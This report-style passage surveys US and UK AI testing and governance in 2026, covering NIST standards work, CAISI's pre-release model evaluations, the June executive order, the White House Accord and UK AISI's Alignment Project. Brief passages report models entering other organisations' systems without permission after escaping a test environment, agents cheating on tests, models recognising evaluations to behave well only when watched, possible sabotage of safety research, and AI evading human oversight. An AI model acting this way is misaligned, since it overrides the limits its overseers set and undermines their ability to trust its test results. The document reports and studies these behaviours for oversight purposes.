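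In February 2026 CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols (shared rules for communication between programs) and research on agents' security and identity. The initiative links trust to sales, as NIST argues that fewer people will adopt agents if they lack confidence in them and the agents cannot work together.

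The initiative began with NIST inviting comments on agent security and on a concept paper about identity and authorisation. NIST also planned meetings on what prevents particular industries from adopting agents. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) said that the security request had drawn about 400 responses and promised guidelines on agent security. Its cybersecurity centre later released a summary of comments on a paper about software and agentic AI. In November NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to limit the damage, with comments open until 18 December. NIST did not mention the initiative when it announced the taxonomy, but the subject is the same.

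A shared vocabulary is useful because two laboratories cannot compare their success rates if they mean different things by "hijacking". But none of these documents is a standard that the airline in the example could ask a supplier to meet.

### TEVV-Athlon

In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for organisations designing their own AI tests, and accepted comments until 6 October. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes four stages that start from an organisation's objectives and end in a custom assessment called a "TEVV-Athlon". The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to whatever the organisation wants to measure.

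The hospital with the appointment software might use it to test whether the software makes clinics fuller without making waiting times unfair, though NIST's own worked example is different. One Event could be a run on last year's appointments, and another a month's trial in a single clinic. The Tools could include a questionnaire for receptionists. The data might cover empty slots, waiting times and differences between groups of patients. A standard accuracy test would miss most of this, because waiting times also depend on what receptionists do with the predictions.

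The American National Standards Institute, which coordinates private standards work in the United States, contrasts the method with "one-size-fits-all tests" in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A custom test is more relevant to the organisation that designs it but less useful to anyone else. If two hospitals assess two products by different Events, a third hospital cannot tell from their results which product is better. The face recognition rankings, by contrast, use the same test for every vendor and do not account for a particular buyer's needs.

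### Paying for development as well as tests

In December 2025 NIST awarded $20 million to MITRE, a non-profit corporation that runs research centres for the federal government, to set up two AI centres. One is for manufacturing and the other for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Both develop AI agents and encourage companies to adopt them.

The manufacturing centre has started a project that aims to use AI to raise production capacity for civilian and military drones tenfold in two years. The other centre is working on agents that detect and repair security problems very quickly in power grids, water treatment, telecommunications, finance and healthcare. In August 2026, NIST described both efforts as two-year sprints that should produce results industry can use. NIST also planned to put up to $70 million over five years into a separate institute for AI in manufacturing,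 with at least as much coming from non-federal sources.

With these awards, NIST has begun to fund products as well as develop tests. The two roles can help each other. Engineers who build a cyber-defence agent discover where it fails, which helps testers decide what to look for, and the centres are also meant to develop evaluations. But funding products gives NIST a stake in how they perform. If one of its own test methods later showed that an agent from the centres was unsafe to connect to a power grid, the finding would embarrass NIST. Having an outside laboratory run the tests and publish the results could avoid this problem. The drone project's headline target measures only output, so the centre could meet it without showing that the drones or the AI are any more trustworthy.

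### Industry influence, vague guidance and thin resources

Critics of such arrangements worry that companies will shape the rules for their own products. Large companies can spare engineers for unpaid committee work more easily than charities can. NIST's account of its own role doesn't resolve this concern. On one page, NIST describes its Information Technology Laboratory, which runs much of this work, as both a "neutral convener" of organisations that disagree and an "active voice for industry" on standards.

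In comments on NIST's testing outline, TechNet (2025), a network of technology company executives, praised NIST for helping practitioners design their own tests "rather than mandating prescriptive TEVV methods". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted a standard that would support innovation and competitiveness as well as public confidence. NIST had proposed the flexible approach before these comments arrived, so they are evidence that business groups liked the outline, but not that they wrote it. Not every company wanted the same thing. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, a body for developers of the most advanced models, asked for separate, detailed guidance on general-purpose systems.

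NIST's main safeguard is openness. Anyone may comment on a zero draft, the comments become public, and an independent standards body makes the final decision. Openness is a reasonable safeguard for zero drafts but a weak one for the consortium, because most of the consortium's records are not public.

The complaint about vagueness is stronger. In its slides, NIST lists test methods and metrics among the topics that urgently need standards and are ready for them, yet the testing draft will not focus on specific methods. NIST says the draft should provide a general structure into which existing and future international standards on AI testing can fit, and its staff contribute to several of those standards, including two on red-teaming. It also argues that uses of AI vary too much for a single procedure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance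 Checklist*, welcomes the flexibility of TEVV-Athlon for this reason.

Flexible guidance can help a careful organisation understand its own system. It is much less useful to a buyer who cannot tell good products from bad, because a vendor can follow it and still choose easy tests. Some of NIST's other work is more specific. CAISI drafted guidance in 2026 on making automated evaluations valid and reproducible, and the grading platform that Kelley reported on in July supplies NIST's own test data. The platform will probably be more useful than the frameworks to buyers who want to compare products.

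NIST's budget limits all of this work. The agency requested $47.7 million for AI in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site. Congress does not always grant what an agency requests, so the figure is only a rough guide to actual spending. The award to MITRE equals about two-fifths of the request. When NIST announced that award, it said it would rely on "existing resources", which suggests that the money had to come from within its budget. Meanwhile, the White House's AI Action Plan gave NIST 31 actions to lead and another 15 to support.

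NIST makes up part of the difference through consortium members, who supply experts, models, data, computing infrastructure and meeting rooms. This is sensible for a small agency, and it brings in knowledge of commercial systems that government staff may lack. But it also makes the first objection harder to answer, because the less NIST can afford to do itself, the more it depends on the companies whose products its methods will test.

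## US government testing of AI models before release

NIST's industry consortium does not evaluate commercial products, but the agency's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) does. It examines the most capable AI models, often before their developers release them, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Developers take part voluntarily, most of the results stay confidential, and the centre cannot stop a release.

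### Three names in three years

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, a new part of NIST, in November 2023. A few days earlier it had issued an executive order that required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which ended that requirement, but the institute remained in place.

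In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The change altered what the centre was supposed to study, but it did not free companies from any rules, since NIST has no power to regulate.

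The centre received its third name after the September 2026 order on the term "super intelligence", but this time little else changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as in June 2025, in the same order and almost the same words. NIST changed "AI" to "SI" and replaced references to its Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff".

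The 2025 change went further. The table compares the tasks Lutnick set with the aims in NIST's November 2024 announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | National security and public safety | National security and American competitiveness |
| Risks named | Nuclear and radiological, chemical and biological, cyber, critical infrastructure, conventional military | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical |
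| Foreign countries' AI | Keep adversaries from misusing American AI | Also compare US and foreign models, and look for backdoors and foreign influence in the latter |
| Dealings abroad | Host a network of AI safety institutes | Oppose burdensome foreign regulation and secure US dominance of standards |
| Role towards industry | Benefit American people and business | Also act as industry's main point of contact in government |

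None of the six tasks includes the word "safety" or mentions nuclear and radiological risks, although CAISI could still test for those risks because the list gives only examples. The 2024 text is an imperfect baseline because it announced a task force and was not a complete mandate. But it shows that the commercial aim predates the Trump administration. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, wanted the institute to use AI to benefit American business as well as the public.

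Much of the work continued under the new names. The 2024 task force, TRAINS, brings experts from other agencies into the testing. It began with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. The centre has also kept working with UK AISI, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

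The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The network has published a list of good practices and open questions in measurement, so its members still compare methods, even though some no longer describe the subject as safety.

### A small centre with a long list of tasks

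CAISSI reports directly to the director of NIST and has offices in Washington and San Francisco. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, it has six small teams, which work on the security of AI agents, the performance of AI in real workplaces, chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, the overall abilities of leading models, and partnerships. At the end of September 2026 none was hiring, possibly because the posts were full or because there was no money for more. The White House's AI Action Plan had given the centre seventeen tasks, and it has received more since.

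Some of these tasks produce methods that any tester can use. CAISI's staff have written about the statistics of model evaluations, monitoring AI after release, and AI agents that cheat on tests. In November 2026 the centre issued draft guidance, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating AI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the difference between what people can do with and without an AI system. It is often a better measure of danger than a test score, because a model that answers hard biology questions adds little risk if its users could have found the answers in a library.

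### What developers hand over and what they get back

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the AI Safety Institute in August 2024, giving it access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST had already renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan, according to its *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

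Developers frequently give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can distinguish what a model is unable to do from what it refuses to do. Suppose the normal version of a model completes only two of 100 tasks that would help an attacker. It might be bad at the tasks, or it might be good at them and refuse. If a version that never refuses completes 60, the model is capable and its safeguards are almost entirely responsible for keeping it harmless. Anyone who got round the safeguards or stole the model could then use it for those 60 tasks. Giving such a version to an outsider is a considerable risk for a company, so developers' willingness to do so is probably the strongest evidence that they trust the centre.

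The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where government specialists can use secret knowledge, for example about weapons, to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous without revealing that knowledge to the developer. Private testing firms would find it hard to do the same.

In return, developers learn about weaknesses in their products. NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements". In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day.

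NIST has not published a pass mark, and developers do not get a grade to show customers. In May it reported more than 40 evaluations, but did not name the models, say how many tests had found a serious problem, or say whether any developer had delayed a release as a result. The count is therefore a good measure of how busy the centre has been, but not of what the tests achieved. It works out at about two evaluations a month if counted from the agreements of August 2024, or nearly four a month if counted from the start of CAISI in June 2025.

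CAISI has agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. Federal buyers could therefore learn more about a model than they would from its vendor's advertising. Private buyers would benefit only if the government shared the findings.

### The evaluations the public can read

In late 2024 the AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart announced a joint pre-deployment evaluation of an American model, OpenAI's o1. Since then, the models CAISI has singled out for published assessments have been Chinese, including two generations of DeepSeek's models, Kimi K3, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. A practical reason is that anyone can download and run these open-weight models, so CAISI needs no agreement to test them and owes their developers no secrecy. But this also means that the centre's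 published criticism falls on foreign competitors of the companies it serves.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* shows how CAISI makes such a comparison. In April 2026 CAISI ran the model on nine tests covering cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had chosen the tests in advance, so it could not select them for their results. Two of them used questions that are not public. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on six of the nine.

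| Test | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; not public) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning; not public) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |

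CAISI combined the scores with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model is like a student with some level of ability, θ, and each task is like an exam question with some difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task depends only on the gap between the two:

P(solved) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where an extra 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, the 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 odds of about 13 to 1, or a 93 per cent chance.

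CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out roughly eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures made its model look equal to American models that were only two months old.

The disagreement has several possible explanations. DeepSeek chose which tests to report. Developers may also train a model, deliberately or not, on questions that are already public. A third explanation, less damaging to DeepSeek, is that every leading model scores above 90 per cent on some of the public tests, which leaves little room for a gap. CAISI checked its own set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published result on one of the science tests.

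The eight-month figure is still less certain than it looks. CAISI gave the five fields equal weight, so one security test could count for as much as three mathematics tests, and it had to estimate DeepSeek's security score from a subset of the puzzles. At the time, it had not published a full description of PortBench, which it built itself. However, an independent estimate is similar. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry estimated that the best open-weight model, by then GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

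CAISI's results on cost suggest that it does not simply report what would please its superiors, although its orders to promote American AI give it a reason to find American models ahead. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found DeepSeek's models behind on both cost and performance. In 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven tests. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. These results help buyers, who could not have worked them out from the price list because DeepSeek charges more than OpenAI for some kinds of use and less for others.

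CAISI also tests whether a model's safeguards work. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model would help to develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models that CAISI used for comparison. It was possibly harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models. Determined users can still get round its safeguards, because they can run an open-weight model on their own computers.

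CAISI finished that assessment on 8 July, three weeks after the model's release. The model's successor, GLM-5.3, came out on 14 August, and CAISI published its findings on 17 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) noted in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI ranked it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. This is fast for a government, but anyone who wanted the model could already have downloaded it. For these models, CAISI can warn users and defenders but cannot advise the developer before release.

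### One model's path through the June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that brought intelligence agencies into the process. He had planned to sign it on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), the administration reportedly considered compulsory reviews but dropped the idea.

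Under the order, a developer that has nearly finished a model unusually good at finding software flaws, for example, can ask the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model". A group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) had 60 days to design classified tests of cyber ability. The NSA's director decides which models are over the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that, because the criteria are secret, a developer may be unable to tell in advance whether its model will qualify.

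If a model qualifies and its developer agrees to a review, the government can have access to the model for up to 30 days before anyone on a list of "trusted partners" gets it. The developer and the government choose the partners together. They might pick a bank and an electricity company, which would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before criminals could use it to exploit them.

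The developer then chooses when to release the model to the public. Officials who find something alarming can ask it to wait, but the order rules out any compulsory licence, clearance or permit. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a briefing by another law firm, WilmerHale, confirms that the government has no veto over a launch. The 30 days limit the government's head start and are not a waiting period before public release.

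The order gives companies reasons both to join and to hesitate. Early users who repair their systems are less likely to suffer an attack that damages the model's reputation, and a developer may value the chance to place a product with banks and utilities before launch. But the developer has to show its most valuable unreleased work to outsiders, and the order leaves the terms that protect its secrets to negotiation. Early access could also reduce competition among customers, because a bank on the list gets a tool that its rivals have to wait for. Ropes & Gray added that foreign developers might be reluctant to submit a model to an American spy agency.

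WilmerHale described the classified review as an extra layer added to the agreements with CAISI. The review also moves the central judgement away from NIST, which normally publishes its drafts and invites comments. The NSA knows more about real cyberattacks, so its tests may well be better, but outsiders will not be able to tell whether they are.

The White House said it had completed the framework for these reviews by its deadline, but as of August it had not published it or said when testing would start, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. Officials were still deciding what NIST and CISA would do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft and sent joint comments. They reportedly asked to keep trying out different versions of a model during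 development without government interference, and the White House agreed.

There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, because a detailed test of a model's attacking skill could help attackers improve their own tools. The case for keeping the procedure secret is weaker. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked for a public framework that would explain which agencies decide, whether independent experts take part and how a developer can appeal. They also argued that if restrictions on American models are unpredictable, customers may turn to Chinese ones that seem easier to get. Companies that want to buy a reviewed model also will not know what the government tested it for or how it compared with other models.

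The framework reportedly leaves out open models. This is a large gap if Barry's estimate is right, since an open model could then match today's best closed models on cyber tasks in little more than half a year. That open model could be free to download without any review, even though the government would have reviewed a closed model with the same abilities.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement in May, did not sign the accord.

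*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models. Engineers monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into systems it should not enter. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that colleagues fix the problems it finds. An external auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three.

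The concern about break-ins came from experience. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models went beyond the limits set for them. Deutscher (2026) observed in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the leading companies already had many of the controls in the Accord, and that these had not always worked. The Accord's new elements are therefore mostly checks on these controls.

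The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, though the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. The Accord also had no dates at first. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, took charge of implementing it. The Force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Force had told AI companies to disclose incidents. On 3 December the Force met the six companies and agreed the following timetable, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) took from a White House statement.

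| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping to the Accord |

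A company can meet the December deadlines by making appointments and an announcement. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, and each company writes its own minimum standards. In the wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the weakest commitment is to the board meeting, which companies "will aim to" hold.

Even so, the 2026 timetable goes further than the last set of promises, because it gives the companies a date by which they must name an auditor. In 2023 seven companies told the Biden White House that independent experts would carry out some of their security testing, but O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press noted at the time that the pledges did not settle who would audit the technology. The quality of the audit will depend on whom the companies choose and how freely that auditor can report. Desai (2026), in *Schellman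 CEO*, asked who would check the auditors, though her own firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work.

According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the Force, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. Such a body could use engineers' knowledge of systems that officials have never seen, but it could also let the six largest developers write standards that suit themselves.

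### The dispute over compulsory review

Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the administration prefers to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, and that the vice president defended this position when the Accord came out. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, put the case more strongly, calling unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to CGTN.

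The best evidence for voluntary testing is that developers have given CAISI unreleased models, and versions without safeguards, that no law obliged them to provide. A company under legal compulsion might supply only what the law required and dispute any further request. Voluntary agreements are also easier to change. CAISI renegotiated its earlier ones in less than two years, while a test written into law in 2024 might by now be measuring abilities that every model has.

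But because participation is voluntary, a company could end its agreement, withhold a particular model, or hand it over only a few days before launch, when there is no time to fix problems. A company is most likely to do this when testing matters most, because a developer with a worrying model and a close rival has the most to lose from delay. The total of 40 evaluations does not show whether this has happened, because it includes only the models that developers chose to share.

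Companies may be less free to refuse voluntary reviews than the name implies, because the federal government is a large customer and controls research money, classified work and export permits. Ropes & Gray expected voluntary reviews to become a standard that companies feel bound to meet. This would increase participation but make the process somewhat less fair. Officials could put pressure on a company without the published rules and appeal rights that normally come with regulation, and small developers without security teams or Washington contacts would find it hardest to cope.

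Trump worries about losing the lead over China. If American models are eight months ahead, as CAISI's figures suggest, a full 30-day wait would use up roughly an eighth of that lead, or less if the developer kept working during the review. The threat to a single company is greater because its American competitors may be only weeks behind, and it could lose customers if it waits and they do not. A compulsory review would make all of them wait, so it could remove one of the disadvantages of cooperating.

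Some members of Congress from both parties want testing to be mandatory. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill in September 2025 that would have the Energy Department run mandatory reviews of advanced AI systems. Republican Marsha Blackburn co-sponsored it. Hawley supported the June order as a safety measure but said that he "would go farther". Two advocacy groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, also welcomed the order and asked Congress to make its protections mandatory. Brad Carson, who leads the second group, called the software flaws that AI had recently exposed a "massive wake-up call".

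Calls for mandatory review can refer to two different powers. Congress could require developers to let the government test a model but leave the release decision to them. That would stop companies from withdrawing from testing and give officials time to warn banks, hospitals and utilities. Or Congress could let an agency forbid a release. The agency could then stop a developer that ignored a serious finding, but it would need a defensible line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. Nobody has published one, and a badly drawn line could keep useful products off the market or give dangerous ones official approval. The case for requiring only testing is stronger at present, because it depends less on the science of evaluating AI models, which is still young.

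Neither power would apply to a Chinese company that puts a model on the internet, so CAISI would still have to test such models after release. Compulsory domestic review would also require many more testers. CAISI completed two to four evaluations a month with cooperative developers. If a law covered more companies and more versions of each model, a shortage of government staff could delay the release of safe models.

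## Britain's funding of AI safety research with company partners

Britain also tests advanced AI models and pays outside researchers to improve the tests and make the models more reliable. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) pays for this research mainly through the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million. Alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend, without harmful side effects, even as the systems become much more capable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, which all sell advanced AI, help pay for the research.

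The government also has a commercial reason for the project. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said that alignment research tackles it directly. This is only partly right, because successful research would make AI more trustworthy but would increase trust only if buyers heard about it and believed it. For example, a theorem about how models learn won't reassure a hospital manager until someone turns it into a product or a test.

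### What changed with the name

The institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name on 14 February 2025, according to a note on Irving's *Why I joined AISI*. The government said at the time that the institute would focus on serious risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Fairness is one of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, so excluding bias narrowed the institute's scope.

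Alignment research continued after the change, and the Alignment Project began five months later. In April 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) described a way to test whether a model would sabotage safety research. The researchers give the model the role of a research assistant inside a leading AI company and observe its behaviour. They also asked models to distinguish records of the institute's real use of a coding assistant from records of similar tasks in a test, and the models did little better than guessing. This is mildly reassuring, because a model must recognise a test to behave well only when tested. But the researchers warn that a model might commit sabotage only when it is very confident of escaping detection, and their tests could miss this.

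"Security" now seems to include the danger of losing control of AI. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) announced that UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government was also considering legal protection for hospitals and utilities against AI systems that evade human oversight.

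In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the institute's parent department and moved the institute and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The Cabinet Office also took over the job of getting public bodies to adopt AI, so the same department now promotes AI use and oversees the institute that looks for its dangers. Three months later, HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

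### The grants and who pays for them

UK AISI has run three schemes for outside researchers. Its *Grants* and *Strengthening AI resilience* describe the two smaller ones.

| Scheme | Size of grant | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | Up to £200,000 | 20 projects on protecting hospitals, financial markets and other systems that adopt AI |
| Challenge Fund, opened March 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 | Work by universities and non-profits on misuse, cyberattacks and the protection of AI systems |
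| Alignment Project, opened July 2025 | £50,000 to £1 million, occasionally more | 60 projects in the first round, in fields from mathematics to cognitive science |

The Alignment Project started with just over £15 million. Its early backers included British and Canadian public bodies, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, which would allow experiments that most universities cannot afford.

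In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government institute and several private funders joined the programme. They added £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI supplies about a fifth of the total funding. The announcements give values for OpenAI's contribution and AWS's credits, but they do not separate public from private money or cash from credits.

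The fund's total is slightly uncertain. In February the government described the £27 million as "available" and planned a second round for the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said the first round had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. On those figures, the average grant was at most about £450,000. The staff who ran the fund have since called it a £30 million project. UK AISI now thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

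Some of the fund's backers pay researchers directly rather than through a shared pool. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reported that four Canadian researchers had received their share through CIFAR, a research organisation in Canada.

### How a proposal gets chosen

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains what happened in the first round to proposals from, for example, a university mathematician with an idea for proving that a training method is safe.

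The mathematician sent a short expression of interest by 10 September 2025. Researchers at UK AISI, called research sponsors, judged it on relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" (whether the results would be usable) and the team's capacity to do the work. If a proposal passed on all five, a sponsor spent about three weeks helping to improve the plan and budget. A separate panel then assessed the full application, and a selection board made the decision. The sponsor did not sit on the panel, because someone who had helped to write a proposal would probably favour it.

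UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. UK AISI removed at least seven-eighths of the applications before an independent panel saw them, and the panel then rejected about two-fifths of the rest. The institute's own view of which research matters therefore probably shaped the portfolio more than the panel did.

A university that wins funding is reimbursed for all its eligible costs, usually monthly, and cannot spend the money on lobbying. The university owns any inventions, but the Alignment Project gets a free, permanent, worldwide licence to use them and can extend that licence to others. In principle, the Project could let an AI company use a publicly funded method without paying the inventor. This would help good safety techniques spread but make it harder to build a business on them.

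### A route to private investment

Companies can also apply. Non-profit bodies and universities typically receive grants, but a for-profit company may instead receive venture capital, where a private investor buys a share of the company. At the launch, the government described this as a way to speed up "commercial alignment solutions".

Such a product might be software that watches a bank's AI agents and stops any that exceed their instructions. The bank would have a reason to buy it, so an investor could hope for a profit. Nobody would buy a proof that a certain kind of oversight must fail, although the proof might be more useful to the world. It therefore makes sense to offer both grants and investment.

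UK AISI warned applicants that projects backed by venture capital might face extra limits on publishing commercial or sensitive information. For example, a start-up that found a flaw in a widely used safeguard might want to sell a fix before disclosing the flaw. The announcement of the first 60 projects mentions no venture capital investments, so it is too early to tell whether investors want what the fund produces.

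### Two funded projects

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training to reduce its errors. Training can end in many solutions that make equally few errors, and engineers find it hard to predict which one they will get. For example, a model that gives true answers can score the same as one that gives the answers its trainers like to hear, if the trainers never notice the difference.

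The Stanford method, Energy Conserving Descent, works roughly like a ball rolling over hilly ground, where lower ground means fewer errors. An ordinary optimiser acts as if friction slowed the ball until it stopped in a valley. Energy Conserving Descent keeps the ball's total energy constant, so the ball keeps moving, and the probability of finding it in each region can be calculated. The team wants to know whether the calculation holds for large models and whether engineers can use it to make the better valleys more likely. Any company that trains models could use the result. The team will also test whether a change to attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, makes training faster and improves performance.

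LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building Scientist AI, a system that tracks where statements on the web came from and how reliable they are. If a manufacturer's advertisement calls a drug safe, the system should learn only that the manufacturer made the claim. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little drive to act as possible. A drug company might use such a system to review evidence, and an AI developer might use the checker to examine another model's plans.

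Bengio also sits on the advisory board that guides the Alignment Project's research focus. UK AISI's rules require it to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of selection, and Bengio is one of the most cited researchers in the field, so LawZero could well have won on merit. It would still help if UK AISI explained how it handled his case.

Other grants are more closely related to testers' everyday work. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) is studying models that can detect when they are being tested. Such models may perform better in tests than in normal use, as did the Volkswagen cars programmed to reduce emissions during official checks. The institute will publish its measurement tools and data openly, so UK AISI, its American counterpart and private testing firms could use them.

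Few results have been published so far. UK AISI recommended that projects last six months to two years, so some may run into 2028. One early paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), examines a technique meant to instil good behaviour partway through a model's training, before final tuning. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published work on similar methods. Independent researchers are therefore using the fund to test ideas that two of its corporate backers are pursuing, which is one of the more useful things it could pay for.

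### Mathematical guarantees and Safeguarded AI

Some of the Alignment Project's advisers hope for proofs of safety, because a proof can cover every situation that meets its assumptions, while tests cover only the situations testers think of. The difficulty lies in the assumptions. Resolution, a non-profit founded by researchers from UK AISI and the research group Timaeus, explains that theorists can prove some training methods safe if they assume that the training is long enough and uses enough data. They have done so for certain simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, which all leading models use. A proof may also show that a training method has a safe end point without showing that real training would reach it.

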